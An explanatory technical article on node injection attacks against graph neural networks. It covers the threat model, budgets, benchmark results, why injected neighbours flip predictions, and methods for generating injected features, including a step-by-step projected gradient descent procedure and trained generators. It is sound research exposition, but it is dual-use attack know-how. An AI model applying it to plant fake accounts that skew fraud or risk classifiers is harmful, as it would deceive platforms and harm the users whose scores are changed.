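# Node injection attacks on graph neural networks: how fake nodes get their features and neighbours

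## What a node injection attack is

A node injection attack targets a graph neural network, a kind of machine-learning model that labels each member of a network using that member's data and the data of the members it connects to. The attacker causes the model to mislabel some of the genuine members by adding new members and connections, without changing anything already in the network. Many papers call this a graph injection attack.

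The usual example is a social or financial platform. *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, uses the example of a payment service such as Alipay, where a model predicts each user's level of risk. An attacker who wants to change those predictions cannot realistically break into the database or log in as other people to edit their friendships, but can easily open a few accounts. The attacker fills in their profiles and sends friend requests to real users, some of whom accept. The model then computes the risk of those users partly from data that the attacker wrote.

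This is the main difference from a graph modification attack, which changes existing links or features and so needs permissions that an outsider seldom has. In the example, a real user must also accept the friendship, but the formal versions of the attack assume that every link the attacker chooses is created. That assumption better fits a citation network, the example that Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prefer in *TDGIA*, because the attacker publishes fake papers, and these can cite other papers without anyone's consent.

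### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes (such as users, documents or bank accounts) and links between them, which most papers call edges. For a graph of $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table in which $A_{ij} = 1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. Links in the standard benchmarks have no direction, so $A$ is symmetric. Each node also has features, a list of $d$ numbers that describe it. For a document, these numbers can represent the words it contains. The lists form the rows of the $n \times d$ feature matrix $X$.

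Node classification means predicting a label for every node when only some of the labels are available. In the experiments in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), the nodes are scientific documents and the labels are document classes. The model trains on 20 labelled documents per class, but it has the features and citation links of every document, including those whose labels it must predict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists fraud detection in transaction networks and protein function prediction among the practical uses of node classification.

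Graph neural networks label nodes by message passing. Each layer merges the current vectors of a node's neighbours into one (by a sum or an average, say) and combines the result with the node's own vector to get its new vector. After one layer, a node's vector depends on its direct neighbours, and after $k$ layers it depends on every node within $k$ links. A simple classifier then turns the final vector into a label.

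The graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling is the version that most attack papers start from. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde{D}_{ii}\tilde{D}_{jj}}}.$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is the matrix of node vectors at layer $l$, with one row per node, and $H^{(0)} = X$ is the feature matrix. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix plus the identity matrix, which links every node to itself so that its own vector stays in the sum. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{D}_{ii} = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the number of links node $i$ has, including the link to itself. Dividing each entry $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{\tilde{D}_{ii}\tilde{D}_{jj}}$ gives $\hat{A}$. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that the model learns in training, which all nodes share. The function $\sigma$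 acts on each entry separately and is usually $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

It helps to write the same layer for a single node $i$ with neighbours $N(i)$:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{D}_{ii}\tilde{D}_{jj}}}\; h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right).$$

The new vector is thus a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, and a neighbour with many links of its own counts for less. Kipf and Welling's standard model has two such layers, and its output is

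$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right),$$

where softmax turns the raw scores of each node, its logits, into probabilities that add up to one over the possible labels.

### The attacked graph

Suppose now that the attacker adds $m$ injected nodes. Both matrices grow. In the notation of Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, with a slightly different subscript, they become

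$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B^{\top} \\ B & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{inj}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The attacker may not change the original graph, given by the blocks $A$ and $X$, but chooses $B$, $C$ and $X_{\text{inj}}$. The $m \times n$ block $B$ records which original nodes each injected node links to. The $m \times m$ block $C$ records links among the injected nodes, and the $m \times d$ block $X_{\text{inj}}$ holds their features. The block $B^{\top}$ records the same links as $B$, so the attacker does not choose it separately.

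In Cora, a small citation graph with 2,708 documents and 1,433 binary features, even one injected node has 2,708 possible links and 1,433 possible features, or 4,141 entries that can each be 0 or 1. There are too many combinations to try them all, and most of the research on these attacks concerns ways to search them. Some papers reduce the number of combinations by fixing a block in advance. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) sets $C$ to zero, so that injected nodes never link to each other, and studies the case of one injected node per target node.

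Zou and colleagues define the attacker's goal as choosing the free blocks to minimise the number of target nodes that the victim model labels correctly. Some attackers go further and try to force one particular label, such as "low risk". Wang and colleagues call an attack targeted when it forces a chosen label, while Dai and colleagues use the term for an attack on chosen nodes, whatever wrong label those nodes receive. Two "targeted" success rates may therefore measure different things.

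### Budgets, timing and access

Without limits, the attacker's problem would be trivial and the attack easy to spot, because a node that linked to every account on a platform or had every feature switched on would stand out. Papers therefore set a budget, but its form varies. Wang and colleagues cap the total number of non-zero entries in $B$, $C$ and $X_{\text{inj}}$ at $T$, so links and features share one allowance. Later papers mostly set separate limits. Zou and colleagues let the attacker inject at most $b$ nodes with at most $d$ links each, and feature values must stay within a fixed range. (Here $d$ is the link limit, not the number of features as above.) Lan and Yuan also use three budgets, but their feature budget caps the number of non-zero features, which suits binary data, where a range would be meaningless.

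Comparing results requires knowing how many nodes and links each attack may add. To attack 100 target nodes at once, Wang and colleagues enlarged the graph by 2.5%, or about 68 injected nodes in Cora, with ten links each on average. Lan and Yuan's main comparison allows one injected node with one link per target, which gives the attacker much less to work with, at least for any single target.

The attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker injects the nodes after training, so the weights $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ stay fixed and only the formula's input matrices change. In a poisoning attack, the attacker injects them before training, so the victim model trains on the enlarged graph and its weights change too. Companies retrain their models periodically as new data comes in, so accounts injected for an evasion attack can later poison the model. In some poisoning attacks,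 such as the one in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the attacker also picks the training labels of the injected nodes. That is a strong assumption for a platform that assigns labels itself, such as a bank that marks accounts as fraudulent only after an investigation.

Evasion attacks seem able to reduce a model's overall accuracy, although Dai and colleagues write that only poisoning can, because evasion leaves the parameters unchanged. Predictions can change even when the parameters don't, and the KDD Cup competition described below was an evasion contest over accuracy on 50,000 nodes.

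The last distinction is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters and can calculate how each new link or feature would change the prediction. A black-box attacker does not have the parameters, but the term covers very different situations. Zou and colleagues' attacker sees the whole graph and the labels of the training and validation nodes, but not the model or its defences. The attacker trains a surrogate model on these data, designs the injected nodes against it, and relies on them also working against the victim model. Lan and Yuan's attacker uses no surrogate model. This attacker can read the target node's neighbourhood and the features of other accessible nodes, and sends the victim model a limited number of queries, reading its prediction scores each time. On a live platform, each query would presumably mean opening an account, getting a link accepted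 and finding some way to see the new score, and few platforms publish scores.

### The benchmark graphs

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few public graphs. Kipf and Welling give the sizes of the first three below, and Zou and colleagues give the rest.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Features per node | Classes | Feature values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | binary |
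| Citeseer (citations) | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | binary |
| Pubmed (citations) | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | word weights |
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 169,343 | 1,157,799 | 128 | 40 | continuous, −1.39 to 1.64 |
| Reddit (forum posts) | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 602 | 41 | continuous, −0.27 to 0.26 |
| KDD Cup 2020 (citations) | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 100 | 18 | continuous, −1.74 to 1.63 |

Copies of the data differ slightly. Wang and colleagues, for example, give Citeseer 3,312 nodes. Kipf and Welling describe Pubmed's features only as a sparse bag of words, which could mean either 0/1 marks for whether a word is present or numerical weights. The commonly distributed version uses weights.

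The type of feature determines how the attacker searches. With continuous features, an attacker can nudge each value in whatever direction hurts the prediction, as attackers on image classifiers do with pixels. Binary features don't allow small changes, so the attacker has to choose which entries to switch on. Wang and colleagues concluded that continuous features make a graph more vulnerable, because an attack on single nodes in Reddit reduced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.07. Their figures support this only weakly. The comparable attack on Cora and Citeseer, which have binary features, left accuracy between 0.08 and 0.11, and the Reddit test used a different model, GraphSAGE, which samples neighbours instead of using them all.

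### Origins

The 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues presented itself as the first study of adding nodes to attack a GCN. Its basic method is greedy and needs white-box access. It starts from injected nodes with no features and no links to the graph, and gives the attack a score

$$J = \sum_{i \in S} \left( \max_c f_{i,c} - f_{i,y_i} \right),$$

where $S$ is the set of target nodes, $f_{i,c}$ is the logit of node $i$ for label $c$, and $y_i$ is the correct label. The score of a node is zero while the model classifies it correctly and positive once some wrong label has overtaken the right one. At each step the method computes the gradient of $J$ with respect to every entry the attacker controls, switches on the link with the largest gradient, then does the same for a feature, and carries on until the budget runs out. Taken literally, the formula gives no gradient for a node that is still correctly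 classified, since both terms are then the same logit. A working version needs some repair, such as taking the maximum over the wrong labels only.

On 100 target nodes in Cora, the attack still cut the accuracy of a GCN that takes a plain average over neighbours from 0.84 to 0.08. Injected nodes with random links and features lowered it only to 0.77, so the damage came mostly from the design of the nodes rather than their number. When Wang and colleagues retrained the model on the enlarged graph, accuracy was 0.06. They also built a variant that trains a second network to tell injected nodes from real ones and penalises the attack when that network succeeds. This variant lowered a separate detector's F1 score, which combines how many injected nodes it finds with how often its alarms are right, from 0.73 to 0.35. However, they had trained that detector on randomly generated nodes, so evading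 it is a fairly easy test.

The preprint by Wang and colleagues appeared eleven months before NIPA, the 2019 method of Sun and colleagues, and already included a poisoning test. Later papers, including the survey by Dai and colleagues, often credit NIPA with introducing node injection. NIPA, which uses reinforcement learning to add links and labels, did much to establish the poisoning version of the problem.

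The attack reached a wider public with KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition with a track for attacking and defending graph models. THUDM's *GIAAD*, the dataset that researchers at Tsinghua University extracted from the competition, keeps its main rules. The graph consists of articles from the academic search service AMiner, with citations as links and word embeddings of the titles as features. Attackers could inject at most 500 nodes, each with at most 100 links and with feature values between −2 and 2, and injected nodes could link to one another. Participants had no access to the victim models or to the correct labels of the 50,000 target nodes, and they injected their nodes after training. Although 500 nodes are less than 0.1% of the graph's 659,574, with 100 links each they can reach every target node once.

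Hundreds of teams took part in the competition. Zou and colleagues later tested the leading attacks against its twelve best defences, averaging accuracy across the defences and giving the most accurate ones the most weight. The strongest attack lowered this average from 68.57% to 64.87%. Against an undefended GCN, most of the top attacks lowered accuracy from 68.37% to below 35%.

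## Why adding a node can change a prediction

A graph neural network predicts a node's label partly from an average over its neighbours, so anyone who can add a neighbour can change that average. This is easiest to see with one layer and one feature per node.

### A worked example

Suppose a model averages a node's value with its neighbours' values, and labels the node positive if the mean is above zero and negative if it is below. The target node has the value 1.0 and its three neighbours have 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the mean is 0.7 and the label is positive. An attacker can inject nodes with any value from −1 to 1 and link each one to the target. The most harmful value is −1. A second target also has the value 1.0 but only one neighbour, with the value 0.4, so its mean starts at 0.7 too.

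| Injected nodes | Mean, target with three neighbours | Mean, target with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 / 4 = 0.70 | 1.4 / 2 = 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.8 / 5 = 0.36 | 0.4 / 3 = 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.8 / 6 = 0.13 | −0.6 / 4 = −0.15 |
| 3 | −0.2 / 7 = −0.03 | −1.6 / 5 = −0.32 |

Three injected nodes flip the first target and two flip the second, although all the original values and links are still in place. In general, if the target and its neighbours supply $n$ values with mean $m$, then $k$ injected nodes with value $-r$ change the mean to

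$$\frac{nm - kr}{n + k},$$

which is negative as soon as $k > nm/r$. A target with more neighbours therefore takes more injected nodes to flip, and so does one whose mean is further from zero. A wider feature range helps the attacker. For the first target $nm$ is 2.8, so an attacker limited to values between −0.5 and 0.5 needs six nodes, while one who may go down to −3 needs only one.

The range limit is weaker than it looks because real nodes have many features. In a linear model with two labels, the "value" in the example corresponds to a score, which is the sum of a node's features, each multiplied by the difference between the model's weights for the two labels. The limit applies to each feature separately, not to the score. With 100 features between −1 and 1 and weight differences of size 0.05, an attacker who sets every feature to its more harmful end gets a score of −5. Adding one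 such node changes the first target's mean to (2.8 − 5) / 5 = −0.44. On the KDD Cup graph, Zou and colleagues kept the features of their injected nodes between −1 and 1, well inside the range of the real values, so no single value would look odd. With binary features, the cap on non-zero entries replaces the range limit.

In the GCN's weighted sum, an injected node with one link has about seven times as much influence on its target as a node with 100 links has on each of its targets. The weighting also reduces the influence of real neighbours that have many links. If each of the first target's three neighbours has seven links, the weighted sum starts at 0.57. One injected node with a single link lowers it to 0.17 and a second lowers it to −0.15, so two are enough to change the prediction.

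### Adding, deleting and relaying

In statistics, the breakdown point of an average is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push the result arbitrarily far. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, apply this measure to the GCN's weighted sum. If a node $v$ has $|N_v|$ inputs, counting itself, an attacker who can add a single value of any size can push the sum arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is therefore $1/(|N_v|+1)$, the lowest possible, compared with 1/2 for the median. Deleting neighbours cannot have the same effect, because the average of the remaining ordinary values is still ordinary.

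Attackers cannot use arbitrarily large values, as Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) acknowledge in a similar analysis in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*. They treat the breakdown point as a worst case and examine one real node under attack, where outliers making up about a quarter of the inputs moved the result outside the region spanned by the genuine ones. Similarly, in the worked example, the first injected node is one of five inputs and lowers the mean to 0.36, below every genuine value.

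Chen, Li and colleagues also measured how often changing a single link is enough to change a node's prediction. They trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and on Citeseer, then tried every possible addition or deletion of one link at every node. Adding the worst link changed the prediction for 79.57% of nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer. Deleting the worst link did so for only 14.26% and 13.77%, and attackers who could either add or delete a link did no better than those who could only add one. A single change could flip the prediction even for a Cora node of degree 12 whose surroundings all belonged to its own class.

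These are graph modification attacks on an undefended model, so the percentages do not apply directly to node injection. The attacker in this test picks the most harmful of about 2,000 existing nodes but cannot change its features. A node injection attacker can design the new node's features, but the node has no neighbours until the attacker connects it to other nodes.

Those links matter in their own right. In the one-layer example, an injected node with value 0 only dilutes the mean (to 0.56 for the first target), and no number of zeros will change its sign. In a model with two layers, an injected node also passes on the features of the nodes it connects. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, work this out for a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step. Let $S_v$ hold the weights of the links between real nodes and injected nodes, and let $\Theta$ hold the model's trained weights. If all injected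 features are zero, the outputs for the real nodes change by

$$S_v S_v^{\top} X \Theta.$$

In the formula, $S_v^{\top}$ first gathers the features of the real nodes linked to each injected node, and $S_v$ then sends the result back to those real nodes. An account with an empty profile could therefore make a low-risk user look risky by befriending that user and several high-risk ones. The formula assumes that the weights of existing links stay fixed, but in a GCN they would shrink a little because each new link raises the degree of the node it reaches.

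### Why every model that uses links is open to injection

The median resists a single extreme value, but a lemma by Zou and colleagues shows that no way of combining neighbours can rule out injection altogether if the model has two properties. The model must be permutation invariant, meaning that renumbering the nodes does not change the prediction for any of them. It must also use the graph's structure, meaning that it makes different predictions for at least one pair of graphs with the same nodes and features but different links. For any such model, there is some graph in which adding nodes, without changing anything else, changes the prediction for an existing node.

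The proof starts from the two graphs that the second property provides, $G_1$ and $G_2$, in which a node $t$ receives different predictions. It combines them into a larger graph that contains $t$ once and every other node twice. The first set of copies has the links of $G_1$, including those to $t$, the second set has the links of $G_2$, and no links join the two sets. An attacker could reach this larger graph from $G_1$ by injecting the second set, or from $G_2$ by injecting the first. If injection could never change a prediction, $t$ would have to keep both its $G_1$ label and its $G_2$ label, which is impossible because the labels differ. Permutation invariance ensures that the prediction does not depend on which set is numbered first.

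The lemma guarantees only that at least one of the two graphs is vulnerable, which need not be the graph a company runs. For example, let $t$ have the value 0.1, and let the other two nodes have the values 1 and −1. In $G_1$, $t$ is linked to the node with value 1, and the mean rule labels it positive. In $G_2$, it is linked to the node with value −1, and the label is negative. In the combined graph, $t$ has both neighbours, so its mean is about 0.03 and the label is positive. Injection therefore changes the label in $G_2$ but not in $G_1$.

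The construction also injects almost as many nodes as the graph already had, far beyond any budget in the literature. But it needs no unusual features, because every injected node is a copy of a real one, and it applies to defended models as well as plain ones. The only sure defence is to ignore links and classify each node from its own features, as a multilayer perceptron does, but this is much less accurate. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the perceptron labelled 61.75% of test nodes correctly on Cora and 52.49% on ogbn-arxiv, while the best defended graph models reached 87.29% and 71.40% on the clean graphs.

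### Injection compared with modification

Since a node injection attacker may not touch existing data, one might expect injection to be the weaker attack. The first theorem of Chen, Yang and colleagues states the opposite for a simplified model. They take a GCN and drop the ReLU step, so that a model with $k$ layers computes $\hat{A}^k X \Theta$ and its output is linear in the features. The weights $\Theta$ are fixed, which makes this an evasion attack. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the attacker's loss, the negative of the training loss, so that a lower value means more damage. For every modification budget $\Delta_{\text{mod}}$ there is then an injection budget $\Delta_{\text{inj}} \le \Delta_{\text{mod}}$ such that

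$$\mathcal{L}(G'_{\text{inj}}) \le \mathcal{L}(G'_{\text{mod}}),$$

where $G'_{\text{inj}}$ and $G'_{\text{mod}}$ are the graphs that the best possible attack of each kind produces. The theorem assumes that both budgets are small compared with the graph and that the original graph has no isolated nodes.

One unit of the budget $\Delta_{\text{mod}}$ allows one changed link or feature entry, while one unit of the budget $\Delta_{\text{inj}}$ allows a whole new node, with up to $b$ links and a full set of features anywhere between the smallest and largest values in $X$. Under the shared budget of Wang and colleagues, which counts every non-zero entry, an injected node would use up much more than a single added link, and the comparison could give a different result.

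The proof turns each modification into an injection. Suppose the modification attack adds a link between a target node $u$ and another node $v$. The injection attack leaves that link out and places an injected node $w$ between them, linked to both. It then chooses the features $X_w$ so that $u$ receives the same output as before. In a one-layer model this is a short calculation. Let $d_u$ and $d_v$ be the original degrees, counting each node's link to itself. The added link would contribute the left-hand side below to $u$, and the injected node, whose own degree is 3, contributes the right-hand side:

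$$\frac{X_v}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}} = \frac{X_w}{\sqrt{3(d_u+1)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v+1}}\; X_v.$$

If $v$ has ten links, $d_v$ is 11 and $X_w$ is exactly half of $X_v$. Because $v$ is not isolated, $d_v$ is at least 2 and the factor is never more than 1. The injected node's features are therefore a scaled-down copy of $v$'s, and they stay within the permitted range if that range includes zero. An isolated $v$ would need a factor of 1.22, which could exceed the limit. The step doesn't work with binary features, because half of a 1 is not an allowed value.

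At this point the two attacks do equal damage. The attacker can still adjust $X_w$ in whatever direction most harms the prediction for $u$, which can only add to the damage, so the injection attack does at least as much. For deleted links and changed features, Chen, Yang and colleagues use a simpler replacement, an injected node linked only to $u$. They only sketch the argument for deletions, but the tests on Cora and Citeseer suggest that deletions add little to an attack. They also note that many of the replacement nodes will be similar, so an attacker could merge them and use less than the full budget.

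The proof is weaker than the one-layer calculation suggests. The replacement matches the output for $u$ but not for $v$, which receives a scaled copy of its own features instead of those of $u$. This matters if $v$ is also a target node. A second problem arises with two layers. An added link puts $v$'s neighbours two links away from $u$, close enough to affect it, but with $w$ in between they are three links away, which is too far. $X_w$ has to make up for their missing influence. Chen, Yang and colleagues assert without proof that $X_w$ stays in range, but it can fall outside. Suppose $u$ and $v$ have 98 links each, $u$ has the value 1, $v$ and its neighbours all have the value −1, and those neighbours have no other links. The injected node would then need a value of about −3.5, but the limit is −1. An attacker might still do as well by linking $w$ to other nodes, so this gap in the proof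 does not refute the theorem.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also compared modification and injection experimentally. Their modification attack changed one link at a time, choosing the one with the strongest gradient. For each link that attack added, their injection attack placed a new node between the same endpoints. It then tuned the features of all the injected nodes by projected gradient descent, which takes small steps along the gradient and keeps the values within range. Injection consistently did more damage to undefended models. Neither attack was the best possible, so the experiment supports the general claim but doesn't test the theorem itself.

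The theorem is limited in practice because it concerns optimal attacks, and attackers have no guarantee of finding the best nodes to inject. A black-box attacker does not even know the weights that determine which nodes are best. A poor injection attack can easily do less harm than a good modification attack. The replacement also needs two links per injected node, so it is impossible under a budget of one link per node, as in Lan and Yuan's main comparison.

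For ordinary GCNs, which keep the ReLU step, the result holds only in expectation, and only assuming that every path through the network is active with the same probability. In a trained model, the active paths depend on the features, so injecting extreme features changes them. The theorem does not cover defended models. For a homophily defender, which removes links between dissimilar nodes, a second theorem in the same paper shows that the ranking reverses under certain conditions, because tuning $X_w$ for more damage also makes $w$ less similar to its target.

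## Generating features for injected nodes

An injected node does most of its damage through its features. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, built an attack that designs both the features and links of an injected node, then replaced each in turn with random choices. On a sample of the Reddit graph, random links reduced the attack's success by about half, and random features reduced it by more. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network*, ran a similar test on citation graphs and also found that the features mattered most.

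### Copied and averaged features

The simplest method is to copy the features of a real node. The attacker must be able to read some of the data but does not need a model, and the copy contains nothing unusual. However, the copy does little harm because its features cannot be more extreme than those of the original node.

Tao and colleagues measured this by injecting one node to change the labels of three nearby target nodes. The victim model was a GCN, and one of the graphs was ogbn-products, which links Amazon products that customers buy together. The percentages are misclassification rates.

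| Features of the injected node | Reddit | ogbn-products | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.89% | 16.28% | 19.70% |
| Copied from any node | 5.43% | 21.69% | 16.49% |
| Copied from the likeliest wrong class | 6.40% | 24.08% | 18.19% |
| Class average plus noise | 13.96% | 21.56% | 16.09% |
| Trained generator (G-NIA, below) | 92.62% | 95.42% | 63.51% |

Copying features from the class that the model most easily confuses with the correct one works slightly better than copying them at random. On Citeseer, the model made fewer errors after either attack than before it. Tao and colleagues suggest that the feature budget was too small there, which could explain why the attacks were weak but not why the model improved.

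The row with averages and noise is Tao and colleagues' adaptation of NIPA, an attack by Sun and colleagues that also chooses the links. The original NIPA averages the existing nodes' features and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Tao and colleagues could reproduce its published results on Citeseer only by leaving the features as decimals. When they converted the features to zeros and ones, the attack did about as well as random copying.

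The size of the noise explains the difference. Citeseer has 3,703 features, so the noise vector has a length of about 61 ($\sqrt{3703}$). A typical Citeseer document has 32 words marked with a 1, which gives its vector a length of about 5.7. The noise vector is therefore more than ten times as long as a real document's, and it includes values such as −0.8 that no document has, so a simple check of the input would catch a node with these features.

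Copying does somewhat better when the attacker chooses the neighbours well. Zhu and colleagues kept their own method of choosing neighbours and varied only the features, adding 5% more nodes to each graph. Averaged over five victim models on Cora, copied features lowered accuracy from 83.41% to 80.83%. Switching on the features that occur most often in the desired class lowered it to 78.10%, and features computed from a surrogate model lowered it to 75.06%. The drop from using the most frequent features was almost two thirds of the drop from using the surrogate model on Cora, but only about a third on Pubmed.

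### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with a surrogate model can calculate how each feature affects the prediction and change it accordingly. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which the attacker carries out as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model on the available graph and labels, then freeze its weights.
2. Record the label that the surrogate gives each target node, since the true labels are usually unknown.
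3. Add the injected nodes, fix their links, and give them random starting features.
4. Run the surrogate on the enlarged graph and compute an attack loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is lower when the targets' recorded labels become less likely.
5. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the injected features only, take a small step against it, and move any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit.
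6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the loss stops falling.

In the notation of Chen, Yang and colleagues, the fifth step is

$$X_{\text{inj}} \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{[x_{\min},\,x_{\max}]}\left(X_{\text{inj}} - \eta\, \nabla_{X_{\text{inj}}} \mathcal{L}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and Clip is the projection that gives the method its name. A common variant uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so that every feature moves by the same amount.

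Suppose an injected node has two features, both limited to the range −1 to 1, and starts at (0.3, −0.2). The loss falls when the first feature goes down and the second goes up. With sign steps of 0.5, the features become (−0.2, 0.3), then (−0.7, 0.8). The next step would give (−1.2, 1.3), which clipping changes to (−1, 1).

In a linear model, the direction in which changing each feature does harm is fixed, so the attacker could set every feature that matters to its upper or lower limit in one step. In a GCN with ReLU, changing the features switches units on or off, which can reverse a gradient. The attacker therefore takes many small steps and may still not find the most harmful combination of features.

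The features also depend on the surrogate model. In Zou and colleagues' experiments on the KDD Cup graph, the same attack lowered the weighted accuracy of the twelve defences by 8.08 points with a GCN as surrogate but by only 4.87 points with GraphSAGE. They suspect that a GCN works best because many other models derive from it. A victim model with a very different design could be harder to attack this way.

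### TDGIA's smooth loss

TDGIA, the attack that Zou and colleagues propose, changes the loss in the fourth step. Let $p_v$ be the surrogate's probability for the recorded label of target node $v$. An obvious loss to minimise is $\ln p_v$, the reverse of the usual training loss. Its derivative with respect to $p_v$ is $1/p_v$, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Zou and colleagues warn that this can make the gradients explode, and they replace the loss with

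$$\mathcal{L}_v = \max(r + \ln p_v,\; 0)^2,$$

averaged over all target nodes. They set $r$ to 4. Once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, the loss and its gradient are both zero and the node no longer affects the optimisation.

The explosion is less of a danger than it appears from the formula. The features affect $p_v$ through the logits, and the derivative of $\ln p_v$ with respect to the logit of the recorded label is $1 - p_v$, which never exceeds 1. Problems arise mainly when a program computes the probability and its logarithm separately, because a tiny $p_v$ can then be rounded to zero. More importantly, the new loss changes how much each target node influences the optimisation, as can be seen from the gradients with respect to that logit.

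| $p_v$ | Gradient of $\ln p_v$ | Gradient of the smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 3.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

With $\ln p_v$, the gradients are largest for target nodes that the surrogate already misclassifies, although changing them further gains the attacker nothing. The smooth loss instead gives the largest gradients to nodes whose label is still uncertain or that are only just misclassified. The cut-off is also safe, because on a graph with 40 classes, a label with a probability below 1/40, or 0.025, cannot be the most likely one.

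TDGIA treats the range limit differently too. If the attacker lets a stored value $z$ grow freely and clips it only on the way into the model, its gradient is zero as soon as it leaves the range, and it stays there. (Clipping after each step, as in the procedure above, avoids this.) Zou and colleagues instead compute each feature as

$$x = \frac{x_{\max} + x_{\min}}{2} + \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2}\,\sin(z),$$

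which lies within the range for any $z$. The gradient vanishes only at the exact points where the sine is 1 or −1.

These changes help only moderately. When Zou and colleagues added the smooth optimisation to a baseline that links injected nodes to random targets, the loss of accuracy on KDD Cup rose from 3.53 to 4.14 points. For AFGSM, a faster gradient method, it rose from 3.83 to 4.09. Much of TDGIA's 8.08 points must therefore come from its rule for choosing neighbours. The optimisation is also slow. With five batches of injected nodes and 2,000 steps per batch, TDGIA runs the surrogate 10,000 times, as many as Zou and colleagues did to train it.

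### G-NIA, a trained generator

Tao and colleagues first measured what gradient descent can achieve with one injected node and one link. Their method, OPTI, treats the node's features and possible links as free variables and optimises them from scratch for each target, reusing nothing from earlier attacks. It raised the misclassification rate of a GCN to 100% on Reddit, 98.60% on ogbn-products and 94.98% on Citeseer. Each attack on Reddit took 1.17 seconds.

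The second method, G-NIA, trains a neural network to produce the injected node. Gradient descent updates the weights of this generator instead of the node's features. Once trained, the generator can take a new target node and output the injected node's features and links in a single pass.

The generator starts with the features. Its inputs are the surrogate's vector $r_t$ for the target node $t$ and two columns of the surrogate's weight matrix $W = W^{(0)}W^{(1)}$. The column $u_y$ belongs to the target's label $y_t$, and $u_k$ belongs to the wrong label that the surrogate finds most likely. Each column lists how strongly every feature raises the score of its label if one ignores the ReLU step. The generator joins the three vectors end to end and passes them through two layers:

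$$x_{\text{inj}} = g\left(\sigma\left([\,r_t \,\|\, u_y \,\|\, u_k\,]\,W^a_0 + b^a_0\right)W^a_1 + b^a_1\right).$$

The matrices $W^a$ and vectors $b^a$ are learned weights. For continuous features, $g$ applies a sigmoid function to each output and rescales it to the range of the real data. For binary features, $g$ is the Gumbel method described below. The difference $u_k - u_y$ is the direction a linear attack would take, so the inputs already provide a good starting point.

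A second network then scores each possible neighbour $c$, which can be the target node or one of its direct neighbours:

$$s_c = \sigma\left([\,r_{\text{inj}} \,\|\, r_t \,\|\, u_y \,\|\, u_k \,\|\, r_c\,]\,W^e_0 + b^e_0\right)W^e_1 + b^e_1.$$

Here $r_{\text{inj}}$ is the surrogate's transformation of the new features alone, because the injected node has no neighbours yet. The generator links the node to the highest-scoring candidates. Because $r_{\text{inj}}$ is among its inputs, the generator can choose links that suit the features. When Tao and colleagues replaced $r_{\text{inj}}$ with zeros, the misclassification rate on Reddit was only 62%.

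Finally, the frozen surrogate labels the enlarged graph, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left(Z'_{t,y_t} - \max_{k \neq y_t} Z'_{t,k}\right),$$

where $Z'$ holds the surrogate's output probabilities after injection. Each term is negative when a wrong label has overtaken the right one. This is essentially the repaired form of Wang and colleagues' score $J$ with its sign reversed. Tao and colleagues define $y_t$ as the true label, which a real attacker would have to replace with the surrogate's prediction.

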